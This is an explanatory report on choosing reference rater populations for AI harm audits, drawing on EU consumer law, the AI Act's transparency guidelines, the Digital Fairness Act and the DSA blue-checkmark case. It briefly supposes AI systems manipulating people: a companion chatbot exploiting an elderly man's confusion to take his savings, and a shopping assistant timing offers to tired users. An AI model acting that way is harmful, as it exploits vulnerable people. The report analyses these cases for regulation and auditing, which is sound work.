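# Whose Judgments of Harm Should Count When Regulators Audit AI Systems

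## Why an audit of AI harm needs a reference population

An AI audit is an independent check on an AI system and the organisation behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, defines an audit as a systematic examination in which a qualified party gathers enough evidence to assure others that an organisation's information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. Auditors verify particular claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and evaluate how a system behaves. Both tasks need a standard. If the standard is that a chatbot must not harass or mislead people, someone has to decide which of its outputs do so. Auditors commonly ask people to make these judgments, but people disagree about them.

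Audits are also becoming a legal duty. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to enact a law requiring large AI developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028.

### How ratings become a verdict

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a chatbot insults people. An auditor defines what counts as an insult and collects a sample of *N* outputs from real conversations or test prompts. The auditor then asks people, called raters, to judge whether each output is harmful and, if so, how severe the harm is. An aggregation rule combines their answers into one verdict per output. If *m* raters judge an output and *k* of them call it harmful, a majority rule marks it harmful when *k*/*m* is at least one half. If the rule marks *H* of the *N*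 outputs as harmful, the harm rate is *H*/*N*, and the system passes when that rate is no higher than a limit fixed in advance.

In *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating the harms of AI systems, each rater picks at most two harms from a list for each scenario, and the researchers keep every harm that at least half of the raters picked. If no harm reaches that threshold, they keep the top-ranked one, so a scenario can end up with a harm that most raters did not choose.

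Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country would call an output insulting, but only 40 per cent in another would. A large panel deciding by majority vote will almost certainly mark the output harmful if its raters come from the first country and clear it if they come from the second. The verdict of a mixed panel will depend on how many raters the auditor recruits from each. If much of the sample divides the two countries this way, whether the system passes the audit will depend on which raters the auditor hires.

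Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge can matter in *ASSERT*, an audit pipeline built at Microsoft. They used AI models instead of human raters to check 120 conversations between GPT-5.5 and a simulated user for deception, and gave every judge the same written criteria. Opus-4.7 rated 80 per cent of the conversations free of deception, GPT-5.5 82 per cent and Grok-4.3 95 per cent. Opus-4.7 and GPT-5.5 had similar totals but flagged largely different conversations: of the 36 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. The choice of judge also changed which system looked better. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, GPT-5.5 scored 82 per cent and Opus-4.7 scored 64; with Opus-4.7 as the judge, GPT-5.5 scored 80 and Opus-4.7 scored 97. These results show that judges can reach different verdicts using the same detailed rubric, but they do not measure how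 much people differ, because no human raters took part.

Fogliato and colleagues expect anyone who reports such a rate to be clear about its "population of interest", meaning a population of transcripts. The rate holds for the conversations that the test design generates, and a claim about real traffic needs a further argument. An audit that relies on ratings must also declare its reference rater population, the defined group whose judgments the auditor treats as the standard and from which the auditor samples raters. The results likewise hold only for that group, so hiring a thousand raters instead of a hundred makes them more precise but provides no more information about anyone else's judgments.

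### Harms that depend on how people take something

Investigators can establish some harms without polling the public, such as when a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice on dosage or a thief uses an AI agent to empty a bank account. Similarly, an auditor needs a chemist, not a poll, to judge whether a model's instructions for a nerve agent would work. The new state laws mostly deal with dangers like these. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as confined to the most severe harms, including assistance with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks.

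Something is offensive partly because people take it badly. Similarly, whether attention counts as harassment depends largely on whether it is unwelcome. Whether a statement is false is a matter of fact, but deception also depends on what listeners conclude from the statement, since a literally true sentence can mislead most of them.

Even for deaths and thefts, auditors still need opinion to judge how bad one outcome is compared with another. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 standardised safety tests and found that 166 rely on simple pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for where the levels lie. Still, judging the severity of an established loss is a narrower problem than deciding whether there was a harm.

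Tighter instructions can reduce disagreement among raters, but they don't remove the need to decide whose judgment counts. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, from a standard, such as "reasonable care", which calls for judgment in the circumstances (both examples are from Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco's *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026). An auditor could turn "derogatory" into a rule by listing forbidden words, and raters would then hardly ever disagree. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) considers this approach and points out that a poor list may produce misleading results. Whoever writes the list also replaces the raters' sense of what is derogatory with their own.

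An example from Guerdan and colleagues shows why raters who disagree are often not making a mistake. Raters have to say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, hearing a fond name for a supporter of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes, hearing a slur from the Second World War. Both readings are reasonable, but the usual practice is to merge the answers into a single "gold label" and count any other answer as an error. Guerdan and colleagues propose accepting any answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading. That works well for grading a model that labels text, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a chatbot should have made the remark to a user in Rotterdam, because the regulator has to choose one answer.

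### The standard, the exposed population and the raters

Discussions of AI harm often conflate three things: the legal standard, the exposed population and the raters. The legal standard is frequently an imagined person from whose perspective a court or regulator views the material. In EU law, for example, the "average consumer" is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and the same traits reappear in the EU's AI Act. The exposed population is the real people the system reaches, and the raters are whoever the auditor hired.

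A company might hire raters in Ohio to judge a chatbot used mainly in Brazil and Indonesia, and then tell a regulator that ordinary users find two per cent of its outputs harmful. The ratings are evidence about people in Ohio, and the company would need data from Brazil to know whether Brazilians would answer the same way. It is a separate legal question whether Brazilians' answers would settle what the law forbids.

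Researchers tend to overlook the empirical question of whether the people who rate a model's outputs resemble the people who will use it. Guerdan and colleagues observe that methods that train a model to reproduce the spread of human ratings assume that they do.

Lord Reed answered the legal question directly in the UK Supreme Court case *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency* (2014), which concerned a public contract for medical services in Scotland. EU law required award criteria that all "reasonably well-informed and normally diligent" bidders would interpret in the same way, and the losing bidder called witnesses to testify that they had understood the criteria differently from the winner. Reed held that this testimony could not show that the criteria failed the test. The diligent bidder is a legal fiction, like the reasonable man on the Clapham omnibus, the traditional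 ordinary person of English law. Both describe a standard that the court itself applies, so testimony from "actual passengers" would be irrelevant even if they could prove that they were reasonable. He added that a test based on what particular bidders understood would make the law less certain and reviews slower.

Surveys of raters probably still have a place in judging harm. Reed accepted that a court may need evidence about circumstances that bear on the standard. An auditor with ten thousand outputs also cannot put each one before a judge, so someone has to assess them in the court's place, and raters are one option. How much weight their answers should get depends on the legal provision. Patel and colleagues note that many legal uses of "reasonable" are meant to reflect, at least in part, how lay people behave and what they believe, but others are not, such as the ban on "unreasonable"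 restraints of trade in US antitrust law.

Raters can also judge harm on behalf of other people, which makes the categories harder to separate. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 raters score AI-generated images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found an image themselves and once for how harmful others would find it. Every demographic group rated harm to others higher, but by different amounts. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. The gap between the two groups was therefore 0.39 points for harm to themselves and 0.19 for harm to others. An auditor who asks only about "others" will see less disagreement, and will have collected guesses about an exposed population from people who may know little about it.

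### Average and reasonable

"Average" describes a population, and an auditor can calculate it from a set of ratings. But the word is ambiguous, because the average of everyone's answers need not be the answer of an average person. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) quotes Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court on the difference between the law's reasonable person and the statistically average American. He described the latter as "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree".

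What counts as reasonable depends partly on what people should do, as well as on what they usually do. Patel and colleagues give the example of a spill on a grocery store floor. A store that cleans it up as quickly as most stores do may still be careless, because stores may usually take longer than they should. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats, an American court said that what is prudent is mostly what is common, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, cite the ruling as an objection to the view that reasonable conduct is simply average conduct.

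The average rating from a local population and the judgment of an ordinary reasonable person can disagree about whether an output is harmful. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how people in the area celebrate weddings, and the answer includes an accurate, polite description of the ceremony of a small religious minority that most of the town dislikes. An auditor has 100 residents rate the answer from 0 (harmless) to 4 (gravely offensive). Seventy give it a 3 and thirty give it a 0. The mean is 2.1, above the midpoint of the scale, so by the average the answer is harmful. An ordinary reasonable person, a hypothetical figure who is neither unusually sensitive nor indifferent, would see a correct answer to a civil question and find no harm in it. If the chatbot had mocked the minority instead, the same residents might have rated the answer acceptable, even though a reasonable person would condemn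 it.

When lay people use the word "reasonable", they seem to mix the average and the ideal. Tobia asked Americans about delays before a criminal trial. Their mean estimates were 17 weeks for the average delay, 7 for the ideal delay and 10 for a reasonable one. Answers on contract offers, loan interest and noisy football grounds also fell between the average and the ideal. Tobia and colleagues later surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil and Lithuania, and concluded that the concept has a shared core across languages and legal systems. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg cite a 2025 paper by Baumgartner and Kneer as a dissent from the finding.

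People who all see the reasonable as a balance between the usual and the ideal will still reach different verdicts if they differ on what is usual or ideal. Wu and colleagues also found that when Americans had to imagine a reasonable person in a defendant's position, they mostly gave that person the features of the defendant that struck people as normal. So if an auditor asks raters "would this offend a reasonable person?" instead of "does this offend you?", the answers will probably still depend on who the raters are, since what strikes people as normal varies with where they live.

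The rest of this report considers who should be asked to judge harm, and on what authority. The candidates include the system's users, everyone it is likely to reach, the people an output is about, and a cross-section of a country's population. The authority might come from a statute, a regulator's guidance or a moral argument about who bears the harm. Yu and colleagues warn that the selection of raters can quietly favor some perspectives over others. If nobody chooses the reference population openly, it consists of whoever signed up for the rating task.

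## The average member of the audience in EU consumer law and the AI Act

Since 1998, EU consumer law has had an official answer to the question of whose judgment counts. In *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a German company that sold eggs in packs labelled "six-grain". A slip in each pack praised the feed's effect on the eggs, but the six cereals made up only 60 per cent of the feed. A food inspection authority objected that the packs misled buyers. The German Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether to find out what buyers actually expected or to work from an idealised buyer.

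The Court of Justice chose an idealised buyer as the standard. National courts must ask what a label would presumably lead an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, to expect. The Court noted that it had usually decided such questions without a survey and thought that national courts could generally do the same. A national court that finds a case particularly difficult may still commission a consumer poll or expert report as guidance. It must then decide, under national law, what percentage of misled consumers is large enough to justify a ban.

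Surveys are therefore more relevant here than in *Healthcare at Home*, where Lord Reed treated the testimony of real bidders as irrelevant. But they can't settle a case on their own. Suppose a court polls 1,000 shoppers and 200 of them believe that the hens ate nothing but the six cereals. The court now knows how common the mistake is, but it still has to decide whether a reasonably careful shopper would make it and whether one shopper in five is too many.

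EU legislators adopted the same figure in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the main EU law against misleading and aggressive selling. They wrote in recital 18, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". Courts and authorities must use their own judgment to determine how the average consumer would typically react. An auditor who finds that a chatbot's sales pitch misled 54 per cent of raters has useful evidence about that reaction, but has not applied the legal test. A regulator could clear the pitch because a reasonably careful reader would have noticed the catch, or condemn another pitch that misled far fewer people.

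### Local meanings, vulnerable groups and cognitive biases

The average consumer varies from country to country. In *Estée Lauder* (C-220/98), decided in 2000, the cosmetics company complained about a rival's firming cream with "lifting" in its name, arguing that buyers would expect results as lasting as a surgical facelift's. The Court of Justice thought that, at first sight, an average consumer ought not to expect this of a cream. But it told the German court to check whether social, cultural or linguistic factors gave the word a different meaning for German consumers. Recital 18 of the directive now includes the same three factors.

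The same claim from a chatbot that sells the cream across the EU could therefore mislead the average consumer in Germany but not in Portugal.

Article 5(3) of the directive sets a separate rule for vulnerable groups. It covers practices likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this effect, authorities judge the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. They do the same when a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children. Authorities therefore judge an advertisement aimed at ten-year-olds from the perspective of an average ten-year-old, not the most gullible one.

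For years critics complained that the average consumer was more rational than real people are. The Italian Council of State put this objection to the Court of Justice in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024. A bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies, and the Italian competition authority argued that the joint presentation could make people think they had to take both. Psychologists use the term "framing" for this kind of influence, in which people choose differently depending on how the same options are presented. The Italian judges asked whether the average consumer was a perfectly rational economic agent or someone with the limits that behavioural research has found in real people.

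The Court of Justice kept the old definition but held that it does not rule out cognitive biases, which can impair even a reasonably careful person's decisions. It did not treat the joint offer as automatically unfair. An authority still has to show that, in the circumstances, the bias would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably informed and careful person. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the ruling lets parties use behavioural evidence to challenge the presumption that consumers are well informed and observant.

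An auditor's rater who is paid to read one chatbot answer slowly, with a list of criteria at hand, is probably more circumspect than a customer reading the same answer on a phone in a queue. After *Compass Banca*, a regulator has a reason to also ask for tests under realistic conditions.

### The two-step test for chatbots

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses this figure to limit a disclosure duty. Under Article 50(1), providers (the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name) must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a natural person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and the context of use. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

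The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the exception. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until all language versions were ready, which are now available on its website. Although the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, they are the most detailed official account of how to construct an imagined person from a real audience.

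In paragraphs 42 to 45, the European Commission places the burden on the provider, who has to "assess and demonstrate" that the exception applies. It ties the imagined person to the average consumer of consumer law and then sets out two steps for constructing that person:

1. The provider identifies the audience. This includes the people for whom it intends the system and anyone else who is reasonably likely to interact with it. If the general public can easily open the system, or if it operates in a public space and can talk to passers-by, they belong to the audience too.
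2. The provider asks how well informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is. The presence of children, elderly people or people with disabilities lowers the expected level, and a purely professional audience can raise it. The provider also considers how familiar the audience is with digital tools and AI, along with the social, cultural and linguistic factors from *Estée Lauder*.

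The provider then asks whether this person would find it obvious that the other party is an AI system. The Commission wants the exception to cover only cases that leave "almost no doubt". In its view, people's general awareness that chatbots exist does not mean that they recognise one when they meet it.

An auditor could turn most of this into a sampling plan. Access records and marketing material would show who the audience is, and a panel with the same mix of ages, disabilities and languages could try the system and report what they thought they were talking to. The Commission does not ask providers to do this, and nothing in the four paragraphs requires a survey or sets a percentage of people who must recognise the AI. A provider could therefore try to make its case by argument alone.

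### How the test works on the Commission's examples

The Commission's clearest example of an obvious interaction with AI is a coding assistant that only professional developers can use. The average member of that audience knows a great deal about such tools and has no reason to expect a human. The example depends on restricted access, so an auditor would first want to know who can log in. If the provider opens the same assistant to anyone with an email address, its foreseeable audience will include hobbyists and schoolchildren, and the provider will have to repeat the assessment even though the software has not changed.

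A robotic companion pet fails the test if it closely resembles a real animal and mimics how animals and people interact. The Commission stresses the object's ambiguity but does not describe the audience. Describing the audience would probably strengthen the case, because the buyer knows what the robot is, but others who stroke it, such as a visiting grandchild or a nursing home resident with dementia, may not.

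Helpdesk chatbots on online platforms also fail to qualify for the exception, because users may take their replies for human ones. This is a harder case than the pet, since many adults have used dozens of such chatbots and a survey might well find that most customers guess correctly within a message or two. The Commission still treats the possibility of a mistake as enough to rule out the exception, because AI systems now write much as people do and an exception that deprives people of information should be narrow.

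### When vulnerable people may be present

The European Commission treats vulnerable people in different ways in paragraphs 44 and 45. In paragraph 44, their presence can lower the level expected of an average member of the audience. Paragraph 45 covers systems open to the general public, including children, elderly people, people with disabilities and people who know little about AI. If the interaction is less obvious to these vulnerable people, the provider cannot use the exception at all.

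Suppose 10,000 people use a shop's chatbot each month. Of these, 9,300 immediately recognise it as an AI system, while 700, mostly children and very old people, believe they are writing to an employee. The average member of this audience probably recognises the chatbot, even after some allowance for the 700. The provider could therefore argue for leaving out the notice under paragraph 44, but not under paragraph 45, where the 700 are enough to require it. Paragraph 45 thus changes the aggregation rule from an average over the whole audience to a veto for its least informed members.

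The Commission's examples suggest that paragraph 45 leaves some room for the exception in consumer products, even though almost every public includes some people who know little about AI. The Commission accepts that the AI is obvious in home appliances when its functions are limited to running the appliance, although children and elderly people live with them. It also accepts computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game, provided that their nature is obvious to all users, "including vulnerable persons". The exception therefore applies when even the vulnerable members of the audience would not be mistaken, which makes the test depend on the most easily misled group rather than the average person.

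The Act's own support for this is doubtful. Article 50(1) mentions only the reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The legislators mentioned vulnerable groups in recital 132, but they asked providers to consider these groups when carrying out the duty to inform, which seems to concern how a notice looks and sounds more than whether a provider needs one. They also limited this to systems "intended" to interact with such groups, while the Commission includes systems merely "reasonably likely" to do so. The Commission argues in a footnote that anyone who intends a system for the public also intends it for the public's vulnerable members. A provider would have a serious argument against paragraph 45 in court.

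The Commission's position is easier to defend on practical grounds. A line of text that identifies a chatbot as AI is easy for a provider to add and barely inconveniences the 9,300 users who already knew, whereas leaving it out could mislead the other 700. The Commission does acknowledge that people stop noticing banners when they see too many. The balance would be different if the same veto decided which answers a chatbot may give, because blocking every answer that some foreseeable group might misunderstand would take those answers away from everyone else too.

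Vulnerable groups also affect the form of the notice. If children may use the system, they must be able to understand the notice. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with vulnerable people, financial or health advice, and AI companions to which users may become attached. Raters who judge whether a notice works would therefore have to include members of these groups, since an office worker can't easily tell whether an eight-year-old would understand it.

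### Deepfakes and the person who is fooled

The European Commission explicitly rejects the average person as the test for deepfakes. Under Article 50(4), deployers (organisations or professionals who use an AI system) must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles real people, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In paragraph 115, the Commission explains that this "person" is not a hypothetical average one, so the deployer has to consider the different kinds of people in the reasonably foreseeable audience. Fooling the children, elderly people or people with less digital knowledge in that audience may be enough to make the content a deepfake.

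Suppose an insurer posts an AI-generated video of a well-known doctor on its public website. In a trial, the video fools 10 per cent of viewers aged 75 or under and 55 per cent of viewers over 75. If only 5 per cent of the audience is over 75, the video fools about 12 per cent of all viewers, and an auditor looking only at this total might conclude that it was harmless. The Commission's test requires separate results for each group, and therefore enough raters in each group to make those results reliable. The Commission does not state what share of the older viewers must be fooled, so the auditor still needs an aggregation rule within each group.

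A deployer that shows a video only to paying subscribers or in a company newsletter does not have to assume that the wider public will see it, and is not expected to consider what third parties do with the video beyond the audience it could foresee. The audience's expectations also matter. Cinema audiences do not take computer-generated background scenery for a record of real events, so standard special effects will usually fall outside the definition, but a film with a fully AI-generated actor is likely to fall within it. Images of dragons or of elephants driving cars are also exempt, because the Commission considers them unrealistic and unable to mislead.

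The assessment is objective. It depends on how the content would appear to its audience, regardless of whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone. The Commission adds that this criterion is separate from deception under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A synthetic advertisement could therefore need a label because it would fool some older viewers, even if a consumer authority finds that it would not mislead the average consumer.

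The Act's wording gives the Commission some support for treating the two duties differently, since the definition of a deepfake refers to "a person" and Article 50(1) to a reasonably well-informed one. In practice, though, paragraphs 45 and 115 lead to similar results for anything the general public can see.

### Whose behaviour counts under Article 5

According to the European Commission, complying with the AI Act's transparency duties does not make a system lawful, and the system may still fall under the prohibitions in Article 5. The Commission issued separate guidelines on those prohibitions in July 2025. Two of the prohibitions concern manipulation, and neither refers to the average consumer.

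Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons". The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

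Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again with the aim or effect of distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distorted behaviour must be that of the vulnerable person or of "a person belonging to that group". Recital 29 lists people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people whose situation may make them easier to exploit. It also excludes common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, such as ordinary advertising.

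Suppose a companion chatbot persuades a lonely man of 80 to send it his savings by exploiting his confusion about who is writing. A regulator could use Article 5(1)(b), which lists age as a ground but does not list loneliness. If the chatbot did the same to a lonely man of 40, the regulator would have to show that his circumstances count as a specific social situation under the same provision, or prove a manipulative or deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a). The company could not defend itself in either case by arguing that an average user would have seen through the chatbot, but it could dispute whether the technique had caused the man's decision.

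Raters can contribute less to judging manipulation than to judging whether a chatbot is obviously artificial. A panel can read transcripts and judge whether the chatbot used deceptive or manipulative techniques. But whether a technique changed somebody's decision is a question about behaviour, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them. An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a version of the chatbot with or without the technique and compare the low-stakes decisions they make.

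The average result of such an experiment could also obscure harm to a few people. If a technique has no effect on 990 of 1,000 volunteers and a drastic effect on the other ten, the average difference between the versions will be small and perhaps undetectable. Article 5 protects "a person", so those ten matter. To find them, an auditor would need to recruit more volunteers from groups that are likely to be susceptible, with safeguards to protect those volunteers.

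### The dispute over the Digital Fairness Act

While the Commission was writing its AI guidelines, it was also preparing to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It asked the public whether the directive's "average consumer" was still realistic. *Digital Regulation*, a briefing from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that the Commission sought views on amending the definition to reflect how consumers behave online.

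BEUC, the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, asks in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a new definition of the average consumer that recognises that everyone is potentially vulnerable online. The Dutch consumer regulator ACM also wants to adjust the concept, arguing that limited time, attention and mental capacity shape consumers' decisions, according to Conventus Law. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the technology industry's trade association, opposes a redefinition because it expects one to create vague standards and upset settled principles of EU law. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and TikTok, takes a middle position in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) and proposes writing the recent case law into the statute.

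In practice, BEUC's and CERRE's proposals probably differ in who has to prove what. If *Compass Banca* were written into the statute, an authority could rely on a cognitive bias but would still have to show that it would materially distort a reasonably careful person's decision. If the law presumed that everyone is vulnerable online, the authority could start from the bias, and the company would have to explain why its design did not exploit it. DIGITALEUROPE has a point about vagueness, since a standard that treats everyone as vulnerable would give a company little idea of which designs are safe. But the present standard is hardly precise either. The law has never attached a number to "reasonably circumspect", and national courts have had to set their own since *Gut Springenheide*.

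The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November 2026, would repeal the directive and replace it with a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly without 27 national versions. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission states that the proposal keeps the substance of the directive, including the general ban on unfair practices, and maintains the existing level of protection. That sounds closer to CERRE's approach than to BEUC's, though on the eve of the proposal's publication, BEUC supported it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Industry objections included duplication, which Peters (2026) raised for the Computer & Communications Industry Association in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*.

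The proposed regulation is not yet law. As of 12 November, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not yet taken positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the 2005 directive remains the law until then.

One disagreement about the text concerns vulnerable consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission would replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability, keep age and credulity, and add any specific misfortune or other circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The Commission took that last phrase from the directive's rules on aggressive selling.

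Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, whatever category they belong to. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the civil liberties network European Digital Rights, is much more critical. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she discusses the new test under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". She writes that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a sales technique, and that companies can infer these states from people's behaviour and adapt to them.

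Both readings have some basis in the wording. The new test would cover a recently bereaved customer, whom the old list left out unless she was old, ill or credulous. But a customer who is only tired after work would probably not meet the gravity requirement, even if an AI shopping assistant had learned to time its offers for that hour. The new test would also make it harder for auditors to recruit the vulnerable group. Panel companies can find people over 75, but they have no ready list of people whose judgment has been impaired by a recent misfortune. Asking such people to rate manipulative sales pitches also raises ethical problems.

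For some of the worst practices, the proposal would remove the need to decide whose judgment counts. It contains a blacklist of ten deceptive designs that would be banned in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An authority would only have to show that a company used a listed design, without asking how an average or a vulnerable consumer would react. Domínguez de Olazábal supports the list because case-by-case assessments of unfairness have failed to stop such designs from spreading.

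For designs not on the blacklist, Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", much as the Digital Services Act already does for online platforms. An authority would again have to decide which consumers this phrase refers to. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission would have the power to add designs to the blacklist, which could reduce the number of these cases over time. Its officials would then judge what manipulates people, and they might or might not consult a survey first.

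## Users and affected groups in the Digital Services Act

Online platforms in the EU already face a ban much like the one in Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act. It comes from Article 25 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms and other services that carry people's content. Providers of online platforms may not design or run an interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service", or that otherwise materially impairs recipients' ability to make free and informed decisions. A recipient is anyone who uses the service, including teenagers, newspapers and companies that advertise there. The legislators did not mention an average recipient or state how careful a recipient should be.

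The Act also covers some AI systems. Its strictest duties, including a yearly independent audit, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the detailed rules for these audits, lists chat functions built on large language models among the things auditors may have to assess.

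### Should Article 25 have an average user?

Some notion of a typical recipient seems hard to avoid. X (formerly Twitter) has more than 100 million users in the EU, and at least one of them will misread almost any button. If misleading one recipient were a breach, no platform could comply. The average consumer is an obvious choice, because courts have used that standard since 1998 and companies can consult the case law.

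But the average consumer standard does not fit Article 25 well. The article protects users who are not consumers, and it covers choices unrelated to buying, such as whether to trust an account. Under Article 25(2), the ban does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, so a court would be borrowing its standard from a law that governs different practices. The directive also has a separate rule for vulnerable groups, and Article 25 has none. A court that imported only the average consumer standard would give children and confused elderly people less protection from deceptive platforms than from deceptive shops. It could import both rules, but it would then be adding a good deal that the legislators left out.

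### The blue checkmark decision

X raised the point in the first case to end in a fine, which the Commission set at €120 million on 5 December 2025. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches, one concerning the blue checkmark beside some users' names.

Twitter (now X) introduced the checkmark in 2009 for well-known people whose identity it had confirmed. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the badge for $7.99 a month. The badge looked almost the same and still carried the word "verified", but buyers did not have to prove who they were. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) found that X had deceived users into believing that it had meaningfully vetted these accounts.

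X objected that nobody had assessed whether "the average EU X user" was at real risk of being deceived. It argued that case law in other areas set the benchmark as a reasonably critical and circumspect average consumer, and that the average user knew about the change from extensive media coverage.

The European Commission neither accepted nor rejected this benchmark, but it relied on consumer law to argue that it did not need to test consumers' reactions. It replied that consumer testing in every case would be a disproportionate burden when the breach was as straightforward as this one. It quoted recital 18 of the consumer directive, which leaves authorities to judge for themselves how the average consumer would typically react.

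The Commission's reply about media coverage better shows the user it had in mind, someone who scrolls through posts, perhaps in a language other than English, and does not investigate what a familiar symbol means. The articles and announcements were mostly in English, while people may use X in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and most dated from 2023 and early 2024. Anyone who joined later or had not followed the news saw only the badge, and X's explanation of it was three clicks away from the timeline.

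X would probably have lost even under its own test, since a fairly observant person has little reason to look up what "verified" means. The choice of user would matter more in a closer case, such as a badge with a one-line explanation that most people read but a sizeable minority miss.

Even public authorities disagreed about what X's users knew. Early in the investigation, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, told the Commission that X's explanation was transparent and that media discussion should have produced "a certain awareness". The regulator had made only a cursory assessment and encouraged the Commission to check. The Commission reached the opposite conclusion.

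The survey evidence came from a 2023 US study by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues. More than half of the respondents thought that the checkmark still required proof of identity, and the study found that older people and those with weaker digital skills might be modestly more likely to make this mistake. X objected that the sample was small and American. The European Commission answered that every sample-based study has limits, and called this one a relevant "statistical consumer test". The Commission gave no reason to think that Europeans understood the checkmark as Americans did.

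The mismatch probably did little harm here. The badge was the same everywhere, and Europeans who don't read English had less chance to learn what had changed. X also had no better evidence, since it had done no research on how users understood the badge. It had acknowledged in its own risk assessment that some might mistake the badge for proof of identity. But if a regulator had to decide whether a chatbot's joke degrades Roma people, a survey of Americans would be a poor substitute for one of Slovaks or Romanians, let alone one of Roma.

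Addictive design is also harder to judge than a false badge. An official can check whether an account has been verified, but whether a feed or a reward scheme keeps people from stopping depends on its effect on them. It may hardly affect most users while a few lose sleep or savings. DSA Observatory (2026) welcomes the Commission's priority on both deceptive and addictive design but considers the Act's scope and enforcement insufficient. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) mentions addictive design among the grounds for the Commission's proceedings against Temu, a shopping platform.

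### People at risk under Articles 34 and 35

Platforms above the 45 million threshold must also look for such effects themselves. Under Article 34, they have to assess at least once a year the "systemic risks" that their services create in the EU. The legislators listed four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
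- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's wellbeing.

Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that the Act lists systemic risks without defining the term. They report that critics worry political pressure and negotiation with the platforms will determine what it means.

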